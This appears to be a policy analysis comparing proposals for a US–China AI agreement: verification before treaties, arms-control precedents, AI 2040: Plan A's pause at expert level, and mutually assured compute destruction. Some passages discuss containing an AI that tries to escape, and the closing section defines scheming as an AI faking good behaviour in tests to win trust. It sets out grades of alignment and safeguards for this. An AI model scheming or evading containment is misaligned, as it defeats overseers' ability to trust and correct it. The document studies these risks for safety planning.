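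### Which checks can start before anyone signs?

The United States and China can already count each other's largest data centres from space without permission. Each can also demand sales records from companies on its own territory. MIRI wants both countries to use their intelligence services before the agreement takes effect, so that each has its own estimate to compare with what the other declares.

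Inspections have to come after an agreement, because inspectors need the host country's permission. MIRI's draft relies heavily on inspectors at first. It would give them constant physical access to the chips and shut any site where they can't confirm what the chips are doing. This requires trained people and patience, but little new technology. Scholefield and colleagues, arguing for international agreements, make the related point that verification will probably need cooperation between countries because the supply chain for AI hardware is global.

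By MIRI's account, its proposed agreement does not have to wait for new hardware. In November 2025 it believed the proposal would be "technically sufficient if implemented today". Engineers still have to develop the least intrusive checks, such as tamper-resistant chips that can restrict or report how their owners use them. MIRI wants these because they would let states permit more uses of AI with fewer inspections.

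Other estimates are less optimistic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) described six layers of checks, some based on hardware and some on people, but said that many of the devices did not exist yet or had not been rigorously tested. *AI 2040: Plan A* allows one to two years to prepare verification.

These estimates differ partly because the inspectors would have different jobs. Inspectors can confirm fairly easily that a data centre has shut down, but it is harder to confirm that thousands of busy chips are being used to answer customers' questions and not to train a new model, particularly if the inspectors aren't allowed to see the company's code. Plan A lets large training runs resume under supervision, so its inspectors would have to distinguish permitted from forbidden training at a scale where MIRI would ban all training.

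How soon verification could be ready also depends on where a treaty sets its compute limit. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed start to regulate models at thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. To enforce the lowest limit, a state would have to watch for projects 10,000 times smaller than those it would watch for under the highest, so verification could be ready for a treaty with a high limit years before it is ready for one with a low limit.

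While states wait for better checks, the clusters that inspectors need to find get smaller. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third every year as algorithms improve. After three years it would be 27 times lower, and one H100 could do more than MIRI's 16-chip cluster can do today. If engineers spent two years making inspectors twice as good at finding hidden clusters, but a dangerous cluster became nine times smaller in that time, the states would still be worse off. MIRI also thinks that large secret state data centres probably don't exist yet, but that governments may build them once they appreciate how superintelligence would affect their power.

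MIRI's judgement that current checks are sufficient may be going out of date. Its draft focuses on training because MIRI assumes that the models already in use are not catastrophically dangerous. MIRI says that once a model can substantially automate AI research, states would have to control how people run it as well as how they train the next one, which would require more invasive checks. METR's November estimate of how far AI has sped up progress at Anthropic suggests this point is much closer than it was when MIRI published the draft.

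### The steps MIRI puts before a binding agreement

The first four of the six stages in MIRI's path to adoption concern verification. In the last two, which follow the agreement, researchers work out how to build superintelligence safely and then the world builds it.

| Stage | Main steps | What MIRI expects them to make possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A joint pledge against certain uses of AI, including first use of AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; each country tracks its chips; verification research begins | Less risk of a sudden attack; data and methods for later checks |
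| 2 | Secure channels between senior officials; yearly confidential disclosures about important AI systems and data centres; advance notice of major training runs | Less risk that one side mistakes AI progress for preparation to attack; a model for disclosures by other countries |
| 3 | Negotiations on limits; joint tests of ways to verify how chips are used | Confirmation that each side is keeping to future limits |
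| 4 | The binding agreement takes effect | Time to work on alignment and other dangers |

MIRI gives two reasons for the sequence as a whole. Arms-control agreements have tended to develop gradually, and governments can take the less demanding steps now, even though they lack the political will for the later ones. MIRI says much less about why any particular stage must come before the next.

The link between joint tests and binding limits has the best historical support. One of the precedents MIRI lists is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974 to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The US Senate withheld approval for years, partly because Americans doubted they could measure Soviet explosions accurately from a distance. In 1988, scientists from each country measured a test at the other's site. The two governments then agreed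 on stronger verification terms, and the treaty entered into force in 1990.

Both governments had said since 1976 that they would respect the limit anyway. They signed first, observed the limit voluntarily, tested the checks together, and only then accepted a binding obligation. This supports MIRI's claim that joint tests come before binding limits, but also shows that two rivals can agree on a limit long before they have satisfactory checks. For AI, a government could copy this order by announcing that it will observe a training limit as long as its rival appears to do the same, while inspectors develop the tests.

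The Stage 2 channels would help officials in a crisis even if the two countries never negotiated about training. The case for requiring them before limits is weaker, because officials cannot use a secure line to find out how many chips the other side is hiding, and the two countries could negotiate a limit through ordinary diplomats.

### Would anyone build the checks without an agreement?

There are good reasons to doubt that verification has to come before an agreement. Without an agreement, a chipmaker has few customers for a chip that sends data to foreign inspectors. The owner of a data centre would have to pay for monitoring equipment and might lose trade secrets. Joint tests also need permission from governments that may not want to admit they are considering a limit.

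Work on verification can begin before an agreement, as it did for nuclear testing. In 1976, an international group of scientific experts began designing a network to detect underground explosions, twenty years before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature. Countries have since built most of the treaty's monitoring stations, although the treaty has not entered into force. They had other reasons to pay for some of this work, since seismologists also study earthquakes. AI companies likewise have other reasons to want secure chips, such as preventing theft, and the American government wants to know whether exported chips have reached China.

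Some research on AI verification is also going ahead without a treaty. In November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a study of what China and the United States could learn from past cooperation. They write that verification could "expand the scope for cooperation" between the two countries. This claim is more plausible than the claim that no agreement is possible without verification.

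The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 shows how a treaty's scope can depend on what each side can verify. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. It left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections. By analogy, a first AI agreement could cover only training runs that need a very large data centre, and leave out smaller runs until inspectors could find them. This gap would be more dangerous than the one in 1963, because AI training becomes 27 times easier every three years, and underground testing did not become easier at that rate.

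### What happened when two powers disagreed about the order

In June 1946, Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, beginning with uranium mining, and would inspect and license the rest. Once that system was working, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of the ones it had. Baruch also insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a state that cheated.

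Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first sign a convention banning nuclear weapons and destroy their bombs within three months of its taking effect. They would work out a system of control afterwards, and the veto would remain. In December, the commission adopted a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan made no progress in the Security Council, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

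Each government proposed the order that was safer for itself. Both had a genuine safety argument, but both were also bargaining. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and laboratories to foreigners while the United States still had the only bombs. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building any.

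The order of steps was probably not the only obstacle. Stalin had already made the Soviet bomb an urgent priority in 1945, and might have rejected any plan that stopped him from getting one. The episode is therefore weak evidence that either controls or disarmament must come first. It is better evidence that countries in unequal positions will disagree about the order even when they claim to want the same result.

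Later negotiators avoided the problem. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged data on their missiles, let inspectors check the figures, and destroyed the missiles over three years under inspection. Neither country had to complete its part before the other began.

The United States and China are more evenly matched in AI than the United States and the Soviet Union were in nuclear weapons in 1946. MIRI estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might take about six months to catch up. Two countries that close could plausibly stop at the same time. MIRI's draft would also let both keep using their existing models, so neither would have to destroy its main asset.

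Stage 2 of MIRI's path could still cause a smaller version of the 1946 dispute, because both governments would disclose the locations and capacities of their data centres before either had accepted a limit on training. Officials in either country could reasonably worry that they were supplying a list of targets, since MIRI's draft treaty permits cyber and military attacks, as a last resort, on sites where somebody is building superintelligence. The two governments could start with the largest sites, which are already visible from space, so disclosing them would reveal little. They could then disclose smaller sites in step with the limits, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with missiles.

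### Plans that put something else first

Under Scholefield and colleagues' Conditional AI Safety Treaty, states would sign before anyone needs to pause. Developers above a compute threshold would undergo audits of their models, security and management, and could continue development until the AI safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable. Governments may find this easier to accept because they wouldn't have to give up any AI progress when they sign.

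The checks would still have to be ready by the time the institutes called for a pause, and nobody can predict when that will be. The institutes would also need convincing evidence that the danger was real. The British institute has said that its tests can't currently certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also cite a researcher named Righetti on a problem Anthropic had with its biology tests: passing them doesn't show that a model is dangerous.

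Righetti recommends planning backwards from evidence that would persuade policymakers, such as a controlled trial in which beginners attempt the relevant laboratory work with and without AI. This is sensible, but Anthropic supported such a trial and found the results ambiguous. Two governments with much to lose from a pause would have even more reason to dispute the results. A conditional treaty therefore postpones the need for verification but also requires better tests of models.

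The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, has published a proposal for a framework convention on AI. States would first agree on general aims and institutions, then add detailed protocols as they learned more. Only an international laboratory could develop AI above a certain risk threshold, and nobody could develop AI above a higher threshold until adequate safety and control mechanisms were available. States could agree to the convention before verification was in place because they would settle the burdensome details later.

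This approach worked quickly for the ozone layer. Countries agreed on a framework convention in 1985 and added binding limits on ozone-damaging chemicals in the Montreal Protocol two years later. They also signed a framework convention on climate change in 1992, but global emissions were still rising decades later. Few companies made the chemicals covered by the Montreal Protocol, and they were developing substitutes. Few companies make advanced AI chips, which should help with monitoring, but a government that wants the most capable AI has no harmless substitute to buy.

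*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence, mutual assured AI malfunction, that needs no treaty. If one country tried to use superintelligence to gain control over the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by attacking the data centres. Each country would hold back because it expected this response.

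Deterrence of this kind still requires some verification, because a country has to find a rival's project before sabotaging it. It would use spies and satellites, which don't need the rival's consent. But it would also have to judge what the rival was doing inside the data centre, and a mistake could start a war. Inspections would make such mistakes less likely, so even supporters of deterrence have a reason to want them.

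MIRI's draft agreement includes deterrence. A country that attacked an AI project would have to explain its reasons publicly, name its targets and stop once the danger had passed, and the Executive Council would review the attack. *The Closing Window* proposes a milder regime of national bans and foreign inspectors. Either regime could start with spies and satellites and add inspectors as governments became willing to admit them.

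### The US–China channel and dialogue

Official talks on AI between the American and Chinese governments began badly. The two governments discussed the dangers at a high level in California in 2023, and a large American delegation went to talks in Switzerland in 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), attendees said the Chinese delegates dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that China naturally sees American proposals for limits "as being a trap". The Soviet Union saw Baruch's plan in a similar way.

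In November 2024, the two countries nevertheless agreed, without any system of inspection, to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration then showed little interest in more talks until the spring of 2026, when the unusual ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems alarmed officials in both countries. The change fits MIRI's expectation that a frightening event can produce political will quickly.

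Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the U.S. and Chinese governments held an AI dialogue before President Xi's visit to Washington in September. After the visit, they announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it. The White House gave no starting date for the channel. It also left unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

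In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said the channel would first require each government to have a domestic system that makes large AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. The first requirement is nearly a feasibility dependency, because a government can't pass on news it hasn't received. But companies sometimes disclose incidents voluntarily, and officials could use the channel for those while lawmakers work on the reporting rules.

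In *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), The Straits Times reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the dialogue to include exchanges on how to test advanced models before release. Less than a week later, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate so that AI always remains under human control.

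Back in Washington the next day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what they would be or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said the two presidents had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that this understanding did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. By 28 November, neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance with it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

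By the end of November, the two governments had taken some of the steps in MIRI's first two stages, but not in MIRI's order. They had agreed on a channel, which belongs to Stage 2, but their announcements did not include the pledge against cyberattacks or the chip tracking that MIRI puts in Stage 1. The early steps evidently don't depend much on each other.

None of these agreements limited how anyone trains AI, so they don't test the claim that verification must come before a binding limit. The two promises about weapons show that rivals will accept a commitment without checks when they give up little by making it. Neither government has much to gain from letting a machine start a war by mistake. A country that secretly broke a training limit might gain a decisive lead, so its rival would have much more reason to insist on inspections.

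Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thought September's modest results might be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. He argued that China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. He still thought talking could help both sides understand the risks and build some confidence.

Export controls may also affect later verification by leaving fewer chips in China for inspectors to count while making the count harder to check. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said that China was ordering few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chips it is allowed to buy, because it was trying to build its own. American officials can ask Nvidia how many chips it has sold to Chinese customers, but they would have to rely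 on China for the records of Chinese manufacturers.

The two governments could begin the joint tests in MIRI's Stage 3 without settling any of these disputes. They could choose one data centre in each country and let inspectors from both try to count the chips and work out whether anyone was using them for training. Neither side would have to accept a limit to take part, and each would learn how much of the other's behaviour it could check.

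## Why does AI 2040: Plan A let AI advance to human-expert level before it pauses?

Even with reliable inspections, the United States and China would have to decide how to use the time an agreement gave them. MIRI would have them stop frontier training until somebody knows how to build superintelligence safely. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* recommends stopping for about one year, then allowing roughly five years of supervised progress, and pausing for a long period only when AI systems match the best human experts.

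AI 2040: Plan A pauses at human-expert level rather than much earlier because it expects any pause to end and aims to get as much safety research as possible out of the pause before then. This means stopping just short of what it treats as the greatest danger. In the scenario's forecast of an unrestrained race, superintelligence arrives only two months after an AI that outperforms top experts.

### The sequence

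| Step | Time in the scenario | What it waits for |
|---|---|---|
| Declare and count AI chips | Late 2020s | A US–China deal |
| Stop training new models | About 2030, for roughly a year | Checks that data centres are only running existing models |
| Negotiate rules for further training | During the stop | An end to the race |
| Resume under open research and a shared ceiling | Early 2030s | Agreement on the rules |
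| Hold at the level of top human experts | Mid-2030s | Models that reach that level |
| Give AI the final say over a few powers, such as nuclear weapons | Around 2040 | Great confidence that the AI is aligned |
| Build superintelligence | 2040 in the scenario, possibly much later | An alignment method that provably works for superintelligence |

The safety argument for stopping early is that diplomats might run out of time if training continued while they negotiated. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligence in 2030 if the two governments don't act.

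When training resumes, the existing companies still build and sell the models, but only in monitored data centres and below a capability ceiling that the United States and China raise together. Companies also have to publish their algorithms and let outsiders examine their models, a rule the plan calls total research transparency. They keep the weights secret, because if the weights were published, a hidden project could use them and anyone could remove the safeguards. The Planned Obsolescence essay *Total research transparency would be nice* supports the rule because people could find out which research is frightening and stop doing it.

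Plan A tries to slow the discovery of better algorithms, so most of the progress in these years comes from adding chips. Progress from chips is easier to control, because inspectors can count them and a government can destroy them if the deal fails, but nobody can take back a published idea. Much of the criticism of Plan A concerns this choice.

AI 2040: Plan A pauses AI at roughly the highest level at which its authors think guards and monitors could contain an AI that was trying to escape. One author wrote in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement that if containment turned out to fail at that level, the pause would have to come at a lower level. So "top human experts" is an estimate of where containment stops working. Regulators who followed the plan would need to test containment at each new ceiling before raising the ceiling again.

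The handover comes before superintelligence because there is much less reason to hurry once people can no longer start a nuclear war or break the deal. Scott Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* that human leaders would go on making policy, but an aligned AI could refuse to launch nuclear weapons for somebody attempting a coup.

### Why not stop earlier and for longer?

Alexander's first reason is that treaties end. START and its successor, New START, limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons for about three decades, but Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran only about two years after it took effect.

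Other treaties between the two nuclear rivals lasted about as long as START. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted from 1972 to 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty from 1988 to 2019. This is good evidence that an AI deal wouldn't last forever, but thirty years is three times as long as Plan A needs and leaves room for a much longer stop. But an AI deal could be more fragile than these treaties, because a state that left it might gain a decisive lead within months, whereas a state that left START could only slowly add to a large arsenal. The Iranian case also shows how quickly a new president can end a deal.

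His second reason is the 1.5 per cent of existing chips that the authors think inspectors would miss. In the scenario's branch about a secret Chinese project, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. Replying to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a review by Zvi Mowshowitz, the authors estimate that this is about a thirtieth of the compute the leading companies had before the deal. According to Alexander, they calculate that such a project would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage.

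AI 2040: Plan A puts the chance that the secret project would both stay hidden and progress fast enough at less than 10 per cent, and concludes that it would not be worth trying. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China might sign the deal and cheat anyway, because the deal would slow America down even if the project failed. This objection weakens the argument that a low chance of success would deter cheating, but it doesn't make the project more likely to succeed.

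The hidden chips could also be a reason to let the lawful models advance. One author argued that a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little if everybody already used expert-level AI. After a complete stop, the same project might slowly overtake everyone else while negotiations about restarting dragged on. A critic replied that a secret AI would have more resources under Plan A, since it could take over a few per cent of the enormous existing data centres and robot workforce. Without them, it would have to build its own, and spies and satellites would probably notice. The author conceded that the answer wasn't obvious.

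Alexander's third reason is that chips and algorithms improve. A model that needs a city-sized data centre today may one day need only a university's computers, and at that point no inspector could find everyone capable of training it.

The second and third reasons interact, and a rough calculation suggests how much algorithmic progress would have to slow. At the rate MIRI cites, the compute needed for a given capability shrinks by a factor of 3 each year, so a project with 30 times less compute would catch up with the companies' pre-deal abilities in about three years. For the gap to last ten years, the yearly factor would have to fall to about 1.4, because 1.4 to the tenth power is close to 30. The model in AI 2040: Plan A is more detailed, but it also depends on a slowdown of this general kind.

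Another critic in the same discussion doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. The critic imagined an American agency of 200 people trying to decide whether an Indian company had published enough about a new training method, while other companies copied it and the president was busy with a war. If algorithms improved at half speed, the gap in the example above would close in about six years.

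The rule about publishing helps a hidden project, which can read the published algorithms too. A reader asked why, with that help, the project would need more than ten years to do what the leading companies would have done in one. An author answered that compute was the main limit, and that the plan relies on chips for progress partly so that fewer discoveries leak. Plan A also expects lie detectors and better monitoring to have ruled out a secret project by 2040.

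These answers are plausible, but they weaken the third reason as an argument against a complete stop. Researchers with less compute and no new models to train would probably find better algorithms more slowly than they would under Plan A. The plan itself permits some of the technological progress that limits how long the deal can last.

In a point that the main scenario leaves out, Alexander adds that the longer people delay AI, the longer they remain exposed to dangers it might reduce, such as pandemics and nuclear war. He thinks this consideration alone would allow a delay of decades but not centuries.

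### How duration drives the order

The case for advancing early depends heavily on how long the deal is likely to last. If the deal has a constant chance *h* of collapsing each year, it survives *T* years with probability (1 − *h*)^*T*. The rates in this table are illustrative.

| Chance of collapse each year | Survives 5 years | Survives 10 years | Survives 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
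| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 9% | 62% | 39% | 15% |

Eli Lifland, a co-author, puts the risk that the deal collapses or becomes much less effective within five years at 35 to 40 per cent, with a wide margin of error. If the risk were the same every year, that would be about 8 to 10 per cent a year, close to the most pessimistic row. He attributes about half of the risk to complete collapse, which on its own is nearer the 5 per cent row.

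If the deal has a 5 per cent chance of ending each year, a plan that needs 20 years will probably not get them. That is a reason to make the first ten years as productive as possible, and Lifland thinks more capable AI systems would help. If the deal ended after three years, he argues, Plan A would have allowed a good deal of alignment research with improving models, while a complete stop would have provided only the extra time. Whether AI systems can be trusted to do that research is a separate question.

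The alternative is Plan S, a complete halt to improving AI. AI 2040: Plan A treats it as a serious proposal, and one author said it might even be better than Plan A. The authors recommend Plan S to people who trust the deal to last and doubt that more capable models would do more good than harm early on. Their preferred version would last at least three to five years, after which development would resume more slowly than in Plan A. They fear that even a well-run Plan S would plausibly collapse into another race within a decade or so.

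Lifland's example of a collapse after three years is less favourable to Plan A than he suggests. The models would not yet have reached expert level, which takes about five years, but the world would already have far more chips for a new race. Plan A does best if the deal lasts long enough for researchers to use expert-level models, but not long enough for a slower approach to succeed. If that means between 5 and 20 years, the chance is about 42 per cent with a 5 per cent yearly risk of collapse. With a 2 per cent yearly risk, the chance is only about 24 per cent, and the deal would probably last more than 20 years. A reader who believes the yearly risk is 2 per cent therefore has good reason to prefer the complete halt.

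The formula also assumes that the risk is the same under both plans, which it may not be. A deal with a 2 per cent yearly risk of collapse is more likely to last 20 years than one with a 5 per cent yearly risk is to last 10. Lifland guesses that Plan S would be less stable than Plan A, though he isn't confident, because the better AI available under Plan A could help people build tools that hold the deal together. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* similarly suggests that AI systems might be able to enforce a rising country's promise to behave well once it is stronger, a promise that other countries normally can't rely on.

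A critic of Plan A argued that the opposite was more likely. Everyone can recognise the line "train nothing new", and once two governments have crossed it, they have no equally obvious place to stop. Under Plan A, officials must also repeatedly judge which models are safe, and a single bad judgement could be fatal. Lifland agreed that the first phase of Plan S would be simpler and harder to get wrong.

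Plan S might also be easier to start. According to *What's the plan for Plan A legislation*, recent political momentum has been much more towards Plan S. This is only one observer's impression, but it is relevant because both plans begin by stopping training. Governments could take that step first and decide later whether to stop for one year or for ten. By then they would know more about how well the deal was working, which they would need to know to choose between the plans.

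### Should the world keep building data centres?

Plan A's building programme depends on three conditions set out by Thomas Larsen: fast growth must bring large benefits, verification must be reliable, and the chips must be certain to be destroyed if the deal ends. The benefits he has in mind mainly concern the danger from hidden projects, so there is less reason to grow quickly if those projects pose little threat.

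In his Forethought essay on "dry tinder", Tom Davidson works out how much faster a new race would go if the deal failed. The AI Futures Project estimates that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI systems, would go about five times faster with every tenfold increase in compute. With a hundred times more chips by 2033, it would go 5 × 5 = 25 times faster, and by 2040 about 600 times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. More countries and companies would also have enough chips to start one.

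Banned algorithms would accumulate alongside the stockpile of chips, because companies would keep publishing algorithms and the participating governments would ban the dangerous ones. A country that broke the deal could then use all the banned algorithms at once.

How much this matters depends on how dangerous the world would be without Plan A. Davidson points out that if an ordinary intelligence explosion were 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, a faster one would add little risk. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented any explosion, and the risk of extinction was 10 per cent, the extra chips might cause the disaster the plan is meant to prevent.

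AI 2040: Plan A addresses this problem with mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada, within reach of the United States. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival country to keep working. If either country cheated, the other would stop the messages and destroy the data centres.

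Davidson doubts that this would work, because inspectors would have to detect cheating within hours or days, and an attack would have to succeed before the cheating country could copy its models elsewhere or send troops to defend its chips. He worries most that the other country would choose not to attack. If the United States cheated and China destroyed its data centres, the United States would destroy China's, and both would lose much of their economies. They would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to stop either country from rebuilding quickly.

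China would also end up weaker relative to the United States. In the scenario, the United States has 35 per cent of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20 per cent, a ratio of roughly two to one. Each country also keeps some older chips in protected storage. If only the stored chips survived, the American advantage would be ten to one. A Chinese leader might therefore reasonably decide to join the race instead of carrying out the threat.

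Nuclear deterrence offers little reassurance here because it discourages countries from attacking, whereas this arrangement works only if they are willing to attack. Radar can also detect missiles in the air, but a government would probably learn about AI cheating from experts who disagreed about the evidence. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that deliberately vulnerable data centres could tempt a country to seize them, strike first or destroy them after a false alarm. He also notes that Plan A treats the host countries as convenient locations rather than as states with their own interests.

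Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval if they detect a violation. This would make the threat more believable, but it would give AI control over weapons during the 2030s, years before Plan A expects people to be confident that any AI is aligned. The threat is meant to protect the period before the handover to AI, but automating it would start part of that handover early.

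Larsen's premise about the destruction of the chips therefore looks like the weakest of the three. The plan might still be safer than an unrestrained race, as AI 2040: Plan A argues. But that doesn't justify the construction programme, because governments could have a deal without the programme.

### Limiting chips instead of algorithms

Davidson's alternative is to ban new chip factories and data centres, then let capabilities rise slowly through better software. One person who worked on the scenario's website favours a similar variant they call Plan A*, which would severely restrict the supply of compute and let algorithms advance at whatever pace they could. This person thinks the restriction alone would gain 15 to 30 years in many possible futures.

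The main argument against the variant is that having little compute would put developers under pressure to use smaller models that reason in "neuralese", strings of numbers that nobody can read directly. If compute is abundant, they can instead run very large models that reason in text people can read. Software discoveries could also help hidden projects catch up, because they are easier to steal than chips. Davidson suggests developing algorithms that only work well on very large systems, which would make them less useful to a secret project.

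He isn't sure which approach is safer, but he has a good reason for trying software first. When nobody knows which choice is right, the one that is easier to reverse should come first. If governments limit chips first and later find that they can't understand the new models, they can still build more data centres. But if they build the data centres first and then find that they can't reliably destroy them, they will have to persuade the owners to give up enormously valuable property. The argument would fail if software progress during the trial leaked to hidden projects, since nobody could reverse the leak.

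Another participant in the discussion wanted to go further and dismantle the supply chain for advanced chips. Governments would destroy many existing chips, the factories that make them, and the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. If the deal collapsed, countries would need perhaps 10 to 20 years to rebuild everything, so even a short-lived deal would produce a long delay and leave time to negotiate another.

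China's efforts suggest that rebuilding would be slow. The country has been trying to make an extreme-ultraviolet machine since about 2019, with help from former engineers of ASML, the Dutch company that makes them. Reuters reported that the team had completed a prototype in 2025, but the government's target for working chips is 2028. This is only one case, and a country in a desperate race might spend much more. One of Plan A's authors said that dismantling the supply chain was plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but worried mainly about hidden chips, which would be worth more if the rest were destroyed. The critic thought most of these chips would break after about five years of use.

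### Could better algorithms escape the controls?

All these plans become weaker if someone discovers a way to train a superhuman AI on modest hardware. One critic considered this likely and thought that Plan A did too little to prevent it. The critic wanted the law to bar researchers from sharing important discoveries with anyone who lacked a security clearance, and also wanted American and Chinese officials to work inside each other's laboratories.

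Plan A is meant to slow algorithmic progress too, partly through the publishing rule itself. A company gains less from paying for a discovery if its competitors can use it immediately. Critics answered that being first would still be valuable and that many good researchers like to publish. Romeo Dean, a co-author of Plan A, has conceded that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation.

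Secrecy would create its own problem, because if officials in both countries knew how to build superintelligence cheaply, neither government could be sure that the other had not secretly built it. Kokotajlo and his colleagues also fear that secrecy would make it harder for people outside the laboratories to judge whether a company's safety claims were true. They are open to stricter rules if there is political support and a way to limit these problems.

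For now, ordinary computers are not a good substitute for AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that hundreds of small chips linked together lose much of their power because of delays and limited memory. One participant in the discussion estimated that about 90 per cent of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of compute. If that is true, controlling chips also slows much of the research that could make chips less important. But an unexpected advance in the other 10 per cent could still defeat every plan that depends on counting hardware, including Plan S.

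### Is it really a deal?

The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A describes in detail how the United States and China would monitor and threaten each other but barely explains how they would settle disagreements. In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning after their release, which would be very profitable but would make safety tests done before release meaningless. Chinese regulators want to allow it and American regulators want to ban it. The US president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and shout at each other, and they eventually agree to a ban.

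The critic argues that agreements normally replace this kind of bargaining with procedures. A government would be reluctant to let a rival destroy much of its economy without first knowing how the two would resolve a dispute. The critic also doubts that China would sign at all. The United States leads in AI by perhaps eight months, but China leads in robots, batteries and much other manufacturing, so Chinese leaders may not believe they need rescuing.

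An author at the AI Futures Project replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. He thought open research and the threat of destruction would improve on the present situation even if governments had to muddle through. China would have less reason to want a deal if it caught up, but America would have more. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* also says that the proposed deal creates no central planner for the world's AI.

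This reply may show that Plan A is better than a race, but it doesn't answer the objection about the order of steps. A complete stop requires one large decision, while Plan A requires a new joint decision every time the ceiling rises or somebody invents a worrying technique. The deal could fail at each of these decisions, and the plan will probably face more of them as AI becomes more valuable.

The two governments could agree in advance that the ceiling stays where it is unless both approve an increase, so that a disagreement would cause delay but add no new danger. They could also keep new techniques out of use until both had approved them. These rules wouldn't solve the harder case, in which both governments have approved a model, it turns out to be dangerous, and only one of them wants to withdraw it. For that, they would need to agree before training resumes that either can order a temporary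 halt, and that the other must obey even if it benefits from the model.

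## Can AI systems help solve alignment before they are aligned?

Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues want to use Plan A's long pause at human-expert level for alignment research, and they expect AI systems to do much of the work. Bowman expects similar help in the second chapter of *The Checklist*. Both plans seem circular. If developers couldn't safely use AI systems for alignment research until the systems were aligned, and couldn't align them without the systems' help, they would have no way to start.

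Neither requirement is absolute. A company can put a misaligned model to work, but alignment is needed to do so safely, and how much is enough depends on the job. AI systems are needed as researchers mostly because time is short. Human researchers might solve alignment on their own in a few decades, but a developer whose rivals are a few months behind can't wait that long.

### Splitting alignment into grades

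The usual solution is to require less alignment from an AI at the start than at the end. Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen do this in the alignment roadmap they wrote to accompany AI 2040, in effect relying on three grades of alignment.

| Grade | What people can rely on | What the AI can then do |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Safeguards catch serious misbehaviour, whatever the AI's goals are | Coding, experiments and other work that people can check |
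| Not scheming | The AI isn't faking good behaviour, so tests show how it will really act | Harder research, with people relying more on tests |
| Trusted | The AI does what people intend even when nobody can check | Manage further AI development and safety work |

A scheming AI deliberately deceives its developers, for example by behaving well in tests so that they will trust it later. The supervised grade relies on safeguards outside the model, like those Bowman wants for early transformative AI (TAI).

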